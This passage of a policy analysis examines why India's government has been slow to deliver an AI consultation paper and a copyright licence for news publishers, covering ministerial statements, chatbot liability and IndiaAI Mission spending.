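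Since the summit, no minister appears to have promised Parliament a date for an amendment. Pande had spoken of changing the law within three years, which gives DPIIT until about December 2028.

Prasada is also the junior minister at MeitY, and in that role he answered a different question about AI companies' liability in the parliamentary session that began in July. The MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots count as "intermediaries", a legal category that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Nadkarni (2026) reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that Prasada said it depended on the service and what the AI system does.

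Kalli Purie had demanded severe penalties when AI systems invent facts. If chatbots had this protection, it would be harder to punish the companies behind them for false news stories. The case for protecting chatbots seems weaker than the case for protecting social networks, because a chatbot company's own system writes the answer. Prasada's reply did not settle whether chatbots have this protection.

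### The delayed paper on AI regulation

MeitY's paper is part of a separate effort to regulate AI, and during 2026 the government changed its mind about whether that required a new law. In December 2025 it told Parliament's upper house that India did not need a comprehensive AI law at that stage. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee asked it to study whether such a law was feasible, according to Singh (2026), in *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law*. By June Vaishnaw wanted a new law, arguing that AI had changed the world since India passed its Information Technology Act in 2000, according to Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*.

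On 9 July S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, said the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting. Vaishnaw then promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) gives the fullest account of what he wanted the paper to cover:

- the safety of AI systems, which he called the most important point
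- deepfakes
- cybersecurity
- harm to users, including psychological disorders
- skills, and making sure that no section of society is left behind

The list does not include payment to publishers, and neither do the lists in IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) and Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026). MeitY could still add it. IANS noted that the government's AI guidelines had recommended looking for gaps in existing law on several subjects, including copyright.

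Even without payment, the paper could help with other parts of Purie's charter. MeitY might treat invented news stories as a harm to users, and rules on deepfakes could include the built-in labels she wanted. Vaishnaw said the industry must take the main responsibility for such risks and called for a "techno-legal" approach that would combine technical tools with the law.

On 23 October he again said that the paper was coming, this time "in the coming weeks". He was speaking at a conference run by NDTV, a founding member of the DNPA, but EconoTimes' account of the speech, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), does not mention payment for news. Later that month, Parliament's IT committee chose 17 subjects for 2026–27. Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026) names AI safety, deepfakes and social media regulation among them,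 but not publishers' income.

By 6 December, about four weeks after the deadline, MeitY had still not published the paper. It attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper added that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption.

This is a believable reason for revising a paper about safety and cybersecurity. But AI models will keep improving, so MeitY could give the same reason for every later delay. The reason also has little to do with paying publishers. MeitY's delay has hurt publishers much less than DPIIT's, because only DPIIT was working on a payment scheme.

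### Why the government may be moving slowly

The government wants news organisations to earn more, Indian AI developers to have cheap training data, and foreign technology companies to invest in India. These aims conflict, but no official appears to have said that the conflict caused either delay.

| Possible cause | Who has given it | Which delay it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI models | MeitY | MeitY's paper, since November |
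| A timetable that was too short | Nobody; an inference from the first paper | DPIIT's paper, until about July |
| Wish to keep training data cheap | Officials support the aim, but the link to the delay is an inference | DPIIT's paper and the amendment |
| Wish to attract foreign investment | Officials support the aim, but the link to the delay is an inference | DPIIT's paper and the amendment |
| The Delhi High Court's ruling and the appeals | Nobody; an inference from the dates | DPIIT's work, but only since July |

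The government's spending shows how much it wants Indian AI models. The IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, has a budget of about Rs 104 billion over five years, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). About 44% is for computing capacity. Less than 2%, or about Rs 400 million (roughly $4.4 million) a year, is for a platform that prepares public-sector data for AI. Norway pays roughly the same amount each year to train AI on its newspapers alone.

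None of the programme's budget headings mentions buying text from publishers. By late July the government had identified 20 proposals for Indian models, including 12 large language models. In October Vaishnaw estimated that India needed 10,000 more AI chips and said the first tender would be for 5,000. If the developers supported by the government had to buy news, the government might bear some of the cost.

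That would be a good reason to avoid separate contracts with every publisher, but a weaker reason to delay DPIIT's licence, because start-ups with low earnings would owe little under it.

The July ruling may have made the government less willing to act. While the provisional finding on fair dealing stands, a government that mainly wants cheap data can get it without a new law. Before July, developers also had reason to want a new law, because the licence would have removed the risk of losing in court. But the ruling cannot explain why the second paper did not appear in February, and DPIIT's committee had earlier decided not to wait for the court.

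The argument about foreign investment has less direct support. Vaishnaw said India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments at the summit, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). DPIIT's proposed royalty would fall mainly on large foreign companies. The government is asking those companies to invest, and it may not want a dispute with the White House like Australia's while it does so.

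But Vaishnaw's figure does not separate foreign from Indian investors, and a company that builds data centres may not develop AI models or owe any royalty. The cost of electricity and land probably matters more to such a company than what a chatbot developer pays newspapers. The closest official support for this explanation is Vaishnaw's statement before the summit that India would deliberately put innovation ahead of tight regulation, which Zee Business reported in *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. He has been calling for a new AI law since June, so that preference may no longer guide the government.

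Poor communication between the two ministries could also slow the work, though Prasada is a junior minister in both and they agreed on a compulsory licence in 2025. A more likely problem is that Vaishnaw, who made the promise to publishers, needs another ministry to change the Copyright Act. He could continue his talks with the platforms without DPIIT, and a voluntary agreement would not need a new law. The government does not appear to have announced any result from those talks since February.
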